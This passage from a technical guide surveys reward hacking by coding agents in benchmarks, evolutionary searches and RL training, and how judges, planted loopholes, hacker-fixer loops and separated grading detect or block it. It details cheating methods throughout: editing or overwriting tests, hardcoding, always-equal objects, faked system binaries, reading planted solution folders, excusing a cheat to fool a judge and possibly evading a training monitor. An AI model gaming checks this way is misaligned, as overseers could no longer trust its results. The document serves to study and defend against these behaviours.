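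Lower precision is harder to classify. TF32 keeps about three significant decimal digits of each input, roughly as many as the 16-bit format that some of NVIDIA's agents used in place of 32-bit arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues treat TF32 as normal practice and let the baseline use it, but switching to 16 bits was the most common hack in SOL-ExecBench. Even there, Lin and colleagues permit lower precision if the output has the right format and meets a tight tolerance. An operator can avoid the dispute by stating the permitted precision in the task and letting the baseline use it too.

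Despite an average speedup of 0.88, GPT-5.5 still beat the faster baseline on 53% of the problems, and an engineer could use those kernels and keep PyTorch for the rest. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test in a 16-bit format, where PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default. GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on the chains, mainly by merging several operations into one kernel.

PyTorch's compiler can also merge operations, but Zhang and colleagues left it out of their baseline. They expect that including it would further lower the models' results on chains and complete networks. Compiled PyTorch isn't always faster than ordinary PyTorch, though. In the original report on the CUDA Engineer, Lange and colleagues gave median speedups on single operations of 1.13 over ordinary PyTorch and 2.53 over compiled PyTorch. On complete networks the medians were 1.29 and 0.92, so the kernels were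 typically faster than ordinary PyTorch but slower than compiled PyTorch. The fairest baseline for each task is the fastest existing version at the permitted precision.

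## Code judges, planted loopholes and attacks on the harness

A candidate can pass every correctness test and run fast when timed accurately, yet still be code a programmer would reject on sight. A judge can catch some of these candidates and miss others. Measuring how often it misses them requires runs already known to be cheating or legitimate.

### HackDetector

GSO (General Software Optimization) is a benchmark in which models speed up real software projects. A patch succeeds if the program stays correct and reaches at least 95% of the speedup that a human expert achieved. Shetty and Jain (2025) noticed that models were saving results between calls, tailoring code to the test workloads and even deleting features. They added a judge called HackDetector, which works in three steps:

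1. It builds a case file with the relevant tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short rubric that separates real improvement from gaming.
2. GPT-5 reads the file several times independently, and each time returns a verdict with reasons.
3. The majority verdict wins, and its share of the votes is the confidence.

On average, HackDetector classified 30% of a model's attempts as hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts, so the tests stopped only the hacks in the remaining 12%. The speed requirement removed many of the hacks that passed, because crude tricks seldom match an expert's speedup. GSO's leaderboard now has a "Hack-Adjusted" column that penalizes detected hacks.

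All these figures are the judge's own counts. Shetty and Jain tuned the rubric by checking hundreds of detected hacks by hand, which exposes false alarms but not hacks the judge missed.

Voting reduces only random errors. If each verdict has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a majority of five is wrong about 6% of the time. But if a particular piece of code fools the judge 80% of the time, the majority is wrong 94% of the time, so voting makes the result worse.

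Using different models as judges helps less than one might hope, because they often accept the same wrong programs. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested three small judges, two from the Qwen family and one from Gemma, on wrong programs. Individually, they accepted 26%, 45% and 60% of them. A rule requiring all three to approve would still have let through 16.4%, compared with about 7% if their mistakes were independent.

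### How often judges are wrong

Judges do well on short programs, as GPT-5 did on the contest problems of Gabor and colleagues, but larger projects are harder. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so every passing run is a cheat. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, acting as judges, caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on short contest problems. On tasks that span many files, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. Newer judges may do better.

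Some of the missed cheats came with a plausible excuse. One task was to stop the web framework Django from using outdated option names for its database connection. The altered test required the outdated name to take precedence when a user supplied both the old and new names. Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote the correct code, saw the test fail, changed the code to prefer the outdated name and justified this as "backward compatibility". The judge accepted the explanation, although the change contradicted the task.

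Judges also depend heavily on the agent's written reasoning. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, had GPT-5.4 score 3,632 known hacks and 2,352 honest runs for suspiciousness. They set the threshold so that 5% of honest runs triggered a false alarm:

| What the judge sees | Hacks caught |
|---|---|
| The full record | 82% |
| The record with mentions of hacking rewritten | 62% |
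| Only the commands and their results | 44% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs are hacks. A judge with the full record would flag 82 hacks and 45 honest runs. Without the reasoning it would flag 44 hacks and the same 45 honest runs, so half its accusations would be false. The first figure may also be flattering, because the team had told these agents to hack, and they had no reason to hide it. An evolutionary search that stores only the candidate's code gives a judge even less to work with. (The commonest exploit was the hollow implementation, which appeared in 2,243 of the hacks.)

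High agreement between judges can be misleading too. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BaitBench*, gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut that raises the public score and fails on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged the runs and agreed on 93.6% of them. The usual correction for agreement by chance is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

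The judges called about 57% of runs hacks, and two judges guessing at that rate would agree about 51% of the time. Correcting for that chance agreement gives a κ of 0.87. This is high, but the judges could see each program's score on the hidden data, which was often enough to tell whether a run was a hack.

The two judges did much worse on a task where the labels were coin flips, so there was nothing to learn. Agents often read the test labels and used them to choose between models, which the rubric didn't count as hacking in itself. One judge called 11.7% of these runs hacks and the other 21.0%. They must still have agreed on about 87% of the runs, but mostly that a run was honest, and κ was only 0.52.

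Two judges can also agree and be overruled, as happened with the fixed loops in the kernel audit by Zhang and colleagues.

### Turning verdicts into rules

A judge costs far more per candidate than a fixed rule and can give different verdicts on the same code. KernelGuard (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, 2026) uses the judge to write fixed rules. It protects public GPU kernel contests, where people and coding agents compete and anyone can read the evaluation code.

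KernelGuard first checks source code against rules from human experts and flags run times that the hardware can't achieve. A judge with access to tools then looks for cheating that these checks missed. KernelGuard turns the judge's high-confidence findings into fixed rules that people can inspect, so later copies of a trick fail without another call to the judge. A rewritten version of the trick may avoid the rule, so the judge is still needed.

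In three contests for AMD hardware, hacks made up 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) before KernelGuard and 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) afterwards. This was not a controlled experiment, and some entrants may have changed their behavior for other reasons. Neither figure includes hacks that nobody recognized.

### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* can also measure cheating without a judge. To create its tasks, a language model alters an existing benchmark's tests. It either changes one expected answer, say from 2 to 3, or adds a copy of a test with a different expected answer, so that no ordinary program can pass both. For the SWE-bench tasks, the team kept an altered test only if both the known-good patch and an empty patch failed it.

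In 2025, GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks in which one expected test answer had been changed, but only 2.9% of contest problems changed in the same way. To pass, models edited the tests, wrote special cases, counted calls so that the same input could give two different answers, or returned objects that compared as equal to anything.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models cheated. On contest problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. o3 still cheated in 33% of cases under the strict prompt. On the SWE-bench version, an option to stop and call for a human lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

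Newer models still cheat on these tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and each model cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks.

A pass proves that the program departs from the specification, but not that the model meant to deceive anyone. An agent could make the tests pass and still tell the user that they conflict with the specification. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that agents in a similar experiment clearly explained the conflict in only 72 of 264 cheating runs (27%).

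### Planted answers

Contradictory tests create an unusual situation in which honest success is impossible. Roth and colleagues left the tasks solvable and planted a way to cheat, using a method that *Hack-Verifiable Environments* first applied to text games. They took 89 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal Bench and added a folder named "admin" to each agent's machine. The folder holds the reference solution, the grading tests and a note describing both. A file monitor records every access to it, so nobody has to interpret the agent's behavior.

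Five models that were current in August 2026 tried every task under five sets of instructions. The table shows the share of runs that accessed the planted files:

| Model | No instruction | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid an information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read "admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
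| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The first column is the hardest to interpret because the note only explains what the files are for. Roth and colleagues say it indicates that agents should stay out, but without a further instruction, an agent could reasonably treat the files as part of the project. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 used the reference code, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. The later columns are clearer evidence of misconduct. GLM-5.2, told not to read the folder's contents, reasoned that running the files might still be allowed.

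Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, because an operator can forbid cheating in general but can't name a loophole that nobody has found. For four of the five models, the general warning roughly halved the rate. Getting the near-zero rates on the right requires knowing the loophole, and an operator who knows it can close it instead.

A model's cheating rate on planted loopholes is a poor guide to what it would do with an unplanned flaw in the scoring code, and it doesn't show whether the code has such a flaw. The monitor covers only the "admin" folder, so it counts an agent that fools the tests in some other way as honest, and the rates are a lower bound on cheating in these tasks. The planted files are also easy to find and clearly labelled, whereas a flaw in a timer takes skill to discover. One kind of cheating does not predict another. Of the four models that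 Roth and colleagues also ran on other benchmarks, GLM-5.2 cheated most often with the planted files and least often on the contradictory tests. On EvilGenie, none of the four cheated in more than 2% of runs.

### The hacker-fixer loop

The way to find flaws in a harness is to attack it, preferably before a search exploits them. Developers usually fix the flaws only afterward. After users found cheating, Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* required a record of every passing run and gave reward hacks a score of zero.

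In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first had three frontier models attack 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. The models saw the task description but not the harness's code, and were told to pass without doing the task. After a judge removed the honest solutions, 3,632 hacks remained across 323 tasks (16%). The team checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand and found no false alarms. The total counts some tasks twice, and a team with some of the same members later counted 409 affected tasks out of 1,860 (22%).

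Many tasks had several flaws. One required a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process, or by replacing the program that lists resolutions with one that printed the expected text. Fixing one flaw leaves the others open, so the team's remedy repeats three steps:

1. A "hacker" model gets up to three attempts to earn the full reward without doing the task. If all three fail, the loop ends.
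2. A "fixer" model studies the successful attack and edits the harness to reject it.
3. A "solver" model attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the loop keeps the edit. Otherwise the loop discards the edit and sends the failure back to the fixer.

The solver is necessary because a harness that rejected everything would stop every attack.

The team extended this basic loop by letting the hacker read the harness's code and having fixers on different tasks share their patches. Reading the code led to attacks that blind attempts missed. For example, one hacker got a reported speedup of 93,862 times by slowing down the reference instead of speeding up its own kernel. None of 49 blind attempts on that task found this attack.

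Gemini 3 Flash played the hacker and the fixer. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the repaired harnesses without seeing their code, both with descriptions of published exploits and on its own:

| | KernelBench, before | After | Terminal Bench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks that succeeded | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Unaided attacks that succeeded | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
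| Honest attempts that passed | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The zeros on KernelBench are impressive, but they come from a single task, matrix multiplication, and an attack counted as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12 times. A candidate that faked a threefold speedup would not appear in the table.

### Why Terminal Bench was harder to repair

All the KernelBench tasks in the experiment use the same harness, so a patch written for one protects the rest. The final harness for matrix multiplication contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own. When the team removed both the patch sharing and the hacker's access to the code, 52% of the known attacks still worked. When they removed only one, 2% or 6% still worked, depending on which.

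Each Terminal Bench task has its own tests, so people fixing the tests can reuse only the standard surrounding code across tasks. Some tasks can't be repaired by editing their tests. For example, one asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test environment the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

The eight known attacks were also of a different kind, because each replaced or interfered with something the harness relied on, such as the command shell or the Python interpreter. A new test can't help much if the program that runs it is fake. The most successful attack left a background process that overwrote the test script, and the repairs lowered its success rate only from 87% to 73%.

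This is another reason to grade in a separate environment, and a follow-up experiment measured how much that helps. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, copy only the expected output files into a clean environment and grade them there. They then run the loop with GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than the attackers. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks:

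| Harness | Honest attempts that passed | Unaided attacks | Attacks with published exploits | Attacks with the harness's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate grading | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separate grading and loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Loop without separate grading | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |

Separation provided most of the protection against the published exploits. Without it, the loop still left 82% of them working. The two experiments used different attackers and slightly different tasks, so the 39% and 5.2% aren't directly comparable, but the last row is strong evidence that the lack of separation was the main obstacle.

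### The patch that blocked honest kernels

The first KernelBench run nearly produced a useless harness. To save money, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with the benchmark's reference implementation. One of the fixers' patches stopped candidates from inspecting the harness at runtime, partly by disabling Python's standard "inspect" module. But PyTorch's "load_inline" function, the usual way to compile a custom CUDA kernel from Python, needs that kind of inspection, and the task instructions use "load_inline" in their example.

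The reference kept passing because it never calls load_inline. In the final harness, 0% of attacks and 0% of honest attempts succeeded. A second patch ran every trial in a new thread (a separate line of execution), which broke kernels that set up their own connection to NVIDIA's matrix library.

One fixer noticed the first problem when an honest kernel failed its test. It narrowed the patch, which raised the pass rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest kernels to 94%, but the next exchange of patches brought the broad version back from other tasks. The team then showed a fixer one honest kernel that failed and asked for the smallest edit that would let it pass. This relaxed both patches, restored the pass rate to 98% and let none of the test attacks back in. The figures in the earlier table include this repair.

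A solver reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. On Terminal Bench, which had a solver, the share of honest attempts that passed still fell by 11 points. In a task to debug a regression program, the fixer added a check against the reference's intermediate values that rejected solutions using a slightly different but valid objective.

Zeng and colleagues check each patch more thoroughly. A reviewing model rejects patches that change the task, the harness reruns saved honest solutions, and a solver then attempts the patched task from scratch. After one patch, all 11 saved solutions passed, but the new one failed because it needed a file that the patched task no longer copied to the grading environment. With all these checks, Opus 5's honest pass rate was about two points below the original. Without them, it fell to 71.2%.

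### When the attacks stop

The later loop cost about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task in recorded model fees, so it is cheap to run before a long search. On one KernelBench task, five rounds of attack led the fixer to supply new inputs for every timed run, which is also the remedy for Twinkle's eigenvector program.

The end of the loop is only weak evidence that a harness is safe, because an attacker that succeeds once in five attempts will fail three times in a row about half the time. Stronger attackers that had the code still succeeded often. After the repairs, Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of attempts on KernelBench when it had the code, but never without it. On 155 automatically generated tasks from another benchmark, SETA, it succeeded in 35% of attempts even without the code or any hints.

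## Combining the safeguards in a search loop

A harness usually needs several safeguards, so its operator has to decide what order to run them in and how much each one reports to the search. For example, a search might look for a faster encoder for an existing compression format. The reward is speed, but the standard decoder must restore every file, and the encoded files may be at most 2% larger than the standard encoder's.

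### A harness for a faster encoder

Each candidate is a single source file. The harness copies it into a clean version of the project and runs it in its own process, without access to the tests. The decoder runs in another process and receives only the encoded bytes.

| Stage | What the harness checks | What the search receives | What the harness withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Build | The file compiles with a fixed set of libraries and never calls the standard encoder | The full error message | Nothing |
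| 2. Visible tests | Twenty small files survive the round trip | The file that failed | Nothing |
| 3. Random tests | Thousands of files, drawn after submission, survive the round trip | The first file that failed | The seed and the other files |
| 4. Size and speed | New, realistic files meet the size limit, and the timed output is correct | A rounded speedup | The files and individual times |
| 5. Judge | The code of a possible parent really does the encoding | A refusal | The reasons |
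| 6. Final tests | The winner handles files from another source and a larger random test | Nothing | Everything |

The third stage can reveal a failing file because the harness never uses that file again. Over many failures, though, the search could learn which kinds of file the generator never draws. The judge's reasons stay secret because revealing them would show the search which pattern to avoid. This also means the search gets no useful feedback when the judge refuses a legitimate candidate by mistake, so a person should read a sample of the refusals.

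Existing search software provides only some of these stages. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) compared three open-source frameworks on ten computer-systems tasks. GEPA tries each candidate on a small batch and runs the full tests only on candidates that improve on that batch. ShinkaEvolve uses only correct programs as parents. OpenEvolve has no correctness gate, so the operator has to write one into the scoring code.

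Running the cheapest check first is a good rule of thumb, but the share of candidates each check rejects matters too. Suppose check A costs c_A and rejects a share r_A of candidates, and check B costs c_B and rejects r_B. Running A first costs c_A + (1 − r_A)c_B per candidate, which is less than running B first if

c_A / r_A < c_B / r_B.

A 10-second check that rejects 2% of candidates should therefore come after a 60-second check that rejects 30%, assuming each check rejects the same share in either position. A scan for dangerous code is an exception, because it has to come before the harness runs the candidate.

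### Why miss rates can't be multiplied

Suppose the random tests, the timed files and the final tests each miss 10% of faulty encoders. Together they would miss 0.1% if their misses were independent, and 10% if they all missed the same encoders. The three separate rates show only that the combined rate is between 0 and 10%.

The checks might share an assumption, for example that no file is larger than 64 kilobytes. An encoder that stores positions in 16 bits, and so can count only to 65,535, may be faster because its tables are smaller. It would work on every test file but corrupt larger ones.

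Suppose 5% of faulty encoders have this fault and pass all three checks. Each check then misses about 5.3% of the others, which brings its own miss rate to 10%. If those other misses are independent, the combined miss rate is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%,

or about 50 times the independent estimate.

Selection then raises the miss rate further. Almost all the faulty encoders that pass the checks have the 16-bit fault, and the search uses them as parents because they are fast. If half of the next faulty candidates inherit the fault, the combined miss rate of the same three checks will be about 50%. A miss rate measured on ordinary faulty programs is therefore too low once the search has adapted to the harness.

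Planting many different faults and counting those that pass every check gives a better estimate. The most useful addition is a check that relies on a different assumption from the existing ones. For example, one file of a few megabytes would catch the 16-bit encoder, and a judge might notice the small counter in the code, but a second set of short files would add almost nothing. Judges can also miss the same faults as each other, as the three small judges in the previous section did.

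### How one false accept spreads

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes Vesper, a search system whose settings could let a false accept spread quickly. Vesper divides its programs into five groups, called islands, each holding at most five. For 70% of new candidates, it draws the parent from the top fifth of an island, which is a single program when the island is full. A false accept with the highest score therefore becomes the parent of about 70% of that island's new candidates. After every 50 candidates, Vesper copies top programs to neighboring islands, so the false accept could reach all five within about 100 candidates.

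Vesper's defense is a second agent that reads each candidate after scoring and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Flagged candidates can't become parents. The team tested this on a standard geometry problem, fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The best human result is 2.634. Each setting had two runs with the same token budget:

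| Model writing the candidates | Agents could query past trials | Candidates flagged | Best score with detection | Best valid score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | no | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Without detection, the stronger model's runs produced scores above 10 billion. After the runs, the team discarded every score above 3, and the best remaining packings were at least as good as those from the runs with detection. The paper credits detection with improving the stronger model's results, but these scores don't support that claim. Detection also used part of the token budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates. The false accepts don't seem to have ruined these searches, though the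 good packings may have come before the first hack.

A simple formula would have caught the absurd scores without a judge. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, which limits the sum of 26 radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. A false score of 2.7 would still pass, so the harness also has to check the circles themselves.

The team concludes that more capable models hack more, based on two models on one task. The weaker model also served as the judge, so it may have missed its own hacks. However, even its runs without a judge had no impossible reported scores.

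False accepts probably do the most damage early in a search. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) tested 12 versions of the search loop on five tasks. New candidates generally became more alike as a run continued, and good early results predicted good final ones. Methods for keeping candidates varied did not reliably rescue a run that started badly.

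Independent sampling avoids inheritance because every prompt starts from the same program. It beat some of the loops but not all. Sakarvadia and colleagues recommend sampling independently first, then starting the loop from a small pool of the best programs, 15 in their main experiment. This raised the scores of established search systems by 2% to 21%. The pool is also a good place for checks that take a lot of time or compute, since a program wrongly accepted there could influence the rest of the search.

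If the operator later discovers a false accept, they need to remove that program and also retest its descendants with the repaired check. The harness should therefore record every candidate's parents so that the operator can find those descendants.

### Limiting what the search can change

The cache search described earlier produced a false accept by editing code outside the permitted section. The encoder harness prevents this by taking only one file from the candidate and supplying the rest of the project itself.

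Cheng and colleagues point out that the code under search is often small enough for people to read, such as the core of a scheduler. They add that correctness is usually easy to verify in this kind of work, for example by checking that a load balancer assigns every task. That is true, but someone still has to write the check, and the incomplete transaction schedules passed because nobody had written one.

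The harness also has to control the data used to calculate the score. CloudCast, one of the ten tasks, asks for the cheapest way to send data between cloud providers. A candidate that supplies its own network data can lower its calculated cost without finding a better route, as in the data-transfer task that Oved and colleagues audited. The harness should therefore supply the price list itself and accept only the route from the candidate.

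Comparing scores with known results can help reveal such exploits. In the CloudCast runs by Cheng and colleagues, the published human method cost 626, and the best average for any framework was 690. A candidate with a reported cost of 100 should be inspected before it becomes a parent.

Some searches have to allow much wider edits. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) used evolutionary search to rewrite a coding agent's scaffold, including its prompts, its tools and the checks it runs on its own work. They froze only the small interface that the evaluator needs. A scaffold could therefore raise its pass rate by loosening one of its own checks, so the evaluator's tests have to stay outside its control.

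The evaluator runs unit tests to see whether the agent's code works. It also attacks the code to test its security. The agent can't see the attacks while it writes. When the search rewarded only working code, security improved only slightly.

Yu and colleagues therefore keep two scores and choose the scaffold whose lower score is highest. Suppose one scaffold produces working code on 90% of tasks and secure code on 50%, while another scores 70% and 65%. The first has the higher average, but the team would choose the second because its lower score is 65% rather than 50%. The two scores don't show how often the code is both working and secure. For the second scaffold, that could be anywhere from 35% to 65% of tasks, so the team measures that rate directly. It also sets aside tasks that never influence the choice.

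The encoder search has the same weakness. If the harness checks only the round trip, size and speed, a candidate can gain speed by removing protection against memory errors, so the harness also needs a separate pass/fail check for memory safety.

### When the score also trains the model

In reinforcement learning, a false accept changes the model's weights, so removing the accepted program afterwards doesn't undo its effect. *Steering RL Training* measured this with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming problems. The harness ran tests through a function called "run_tests", which a candidate could replace with its own version. The prompt named the function but didn't mention that it could be replaced.

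Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end it was hacking in about 79% of answers, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still supplied its own test function. It did this even when the evaluators changed the function's name. A model trained on the same problems without the loophole almost never hacked.

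The team tried three remedies. Two used a monitor to flag hacks during training. One of these subtracted a penalty from the reward, and the other, called screening, left flagged answers out of the update. The third remedy, inoculation prompting, asked the model to hack during training and removed that request afterwards, so that the model might link hacking to the prompt.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. The models trained with these methods also solved more problems than the one trained without a loophole. Screening was slightly less effective, perhaps because it didn't remove correct answers that also replaced the test function, and these continued to reinforce hacking. Inoculation gave inconsistent results, and the prompt that worked best reduced coding performance the most.

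Real monitors make mistakes, and simple arithmetic shows why a penalty can then be too small. Suppose a passing answer earns 1, a flagged answer loses 1, and the monitor is right 90% of the time. A correct answer earns 0.9 on average, a hack 0.1 and an honest wrong answer −0.1. The model does best by solving the problem, but if it can't, hacking still pays. If the monitor flags a share r of hacks and a smaller share q of honest answers, the penalty has to exceed

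1 / (r − q).

With r at 90% and q at 10%, that is 1.25. The penalty in the experiment equaled the reward for a correct answer, and the model learned to hack in one of the three runs with a 90% accurate monitor.

This formula is only a rough guide. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge, was right only about half the time during training, though it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks. It still gave some protection when used as a penalty, but when it was used for screening, the model learned to hack in two of three runs. In both cases, the model learned less about programming because the judge flagged so many honest answers.

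Some models may also have learned to get past the monitor. In runs that ended in hacking, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to finish. In one of these runs, the answers became much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. There were too few such runs to show that evasion caused the drop.

In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit produced less hacking than the team expected. The team suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry hacking from one problem to another. A single trick that works on every problem is probably easier to learn.

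The best remedy for the "run_tests" loophole is to keep the tests in a separate process, where the candidate can't replace them. Monitors are more useful for loopholes that nobody has found yet.

### Do better-behaved models need fewer checks?

Some recent models rarely cheat in tests, so many of these safeguards might seem unnecessary. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

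Choosing a model that rarely cheats helps when an agent makes only a few attempts. If the model cheats on 0.8% of attempts, ten independent attempts have a 92% chance of containing no cheating, but 500 have only about a 2% chance, and a search may keep an attempt that cheated. A model that doesn't cheat can still write a faulty encoder by accident, and the tests have to catch that too.

Cheating rates measured in tests may also be too low. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task with a planted shortcut, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. If the result holds more widely, a model that recognizes a test could look safer than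 it is in ordinary use.

A search loop also shows the model earlier work, which most tests do not. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. When these agents were given a new problem with an empty record, 70% still cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work.

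Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. It is unclear how much of that was copying, because 33% of agents in another experiment cheated with nothing to copy, after being told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted.

Vesper may show the same effect, since the stronger model's share of flagged candidates was about twice as high when its agents could query past trials. With only two runs per setting, this could be chance.

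Low cheating rates for agents working alone therefore don't justify removing the judge from the encoder search. The judge should review each candidate before any other agent sees it. If the judge rejects a candidate, the harness should keep the code for human reviewers but remove it from every prompt and database that the agents can read.
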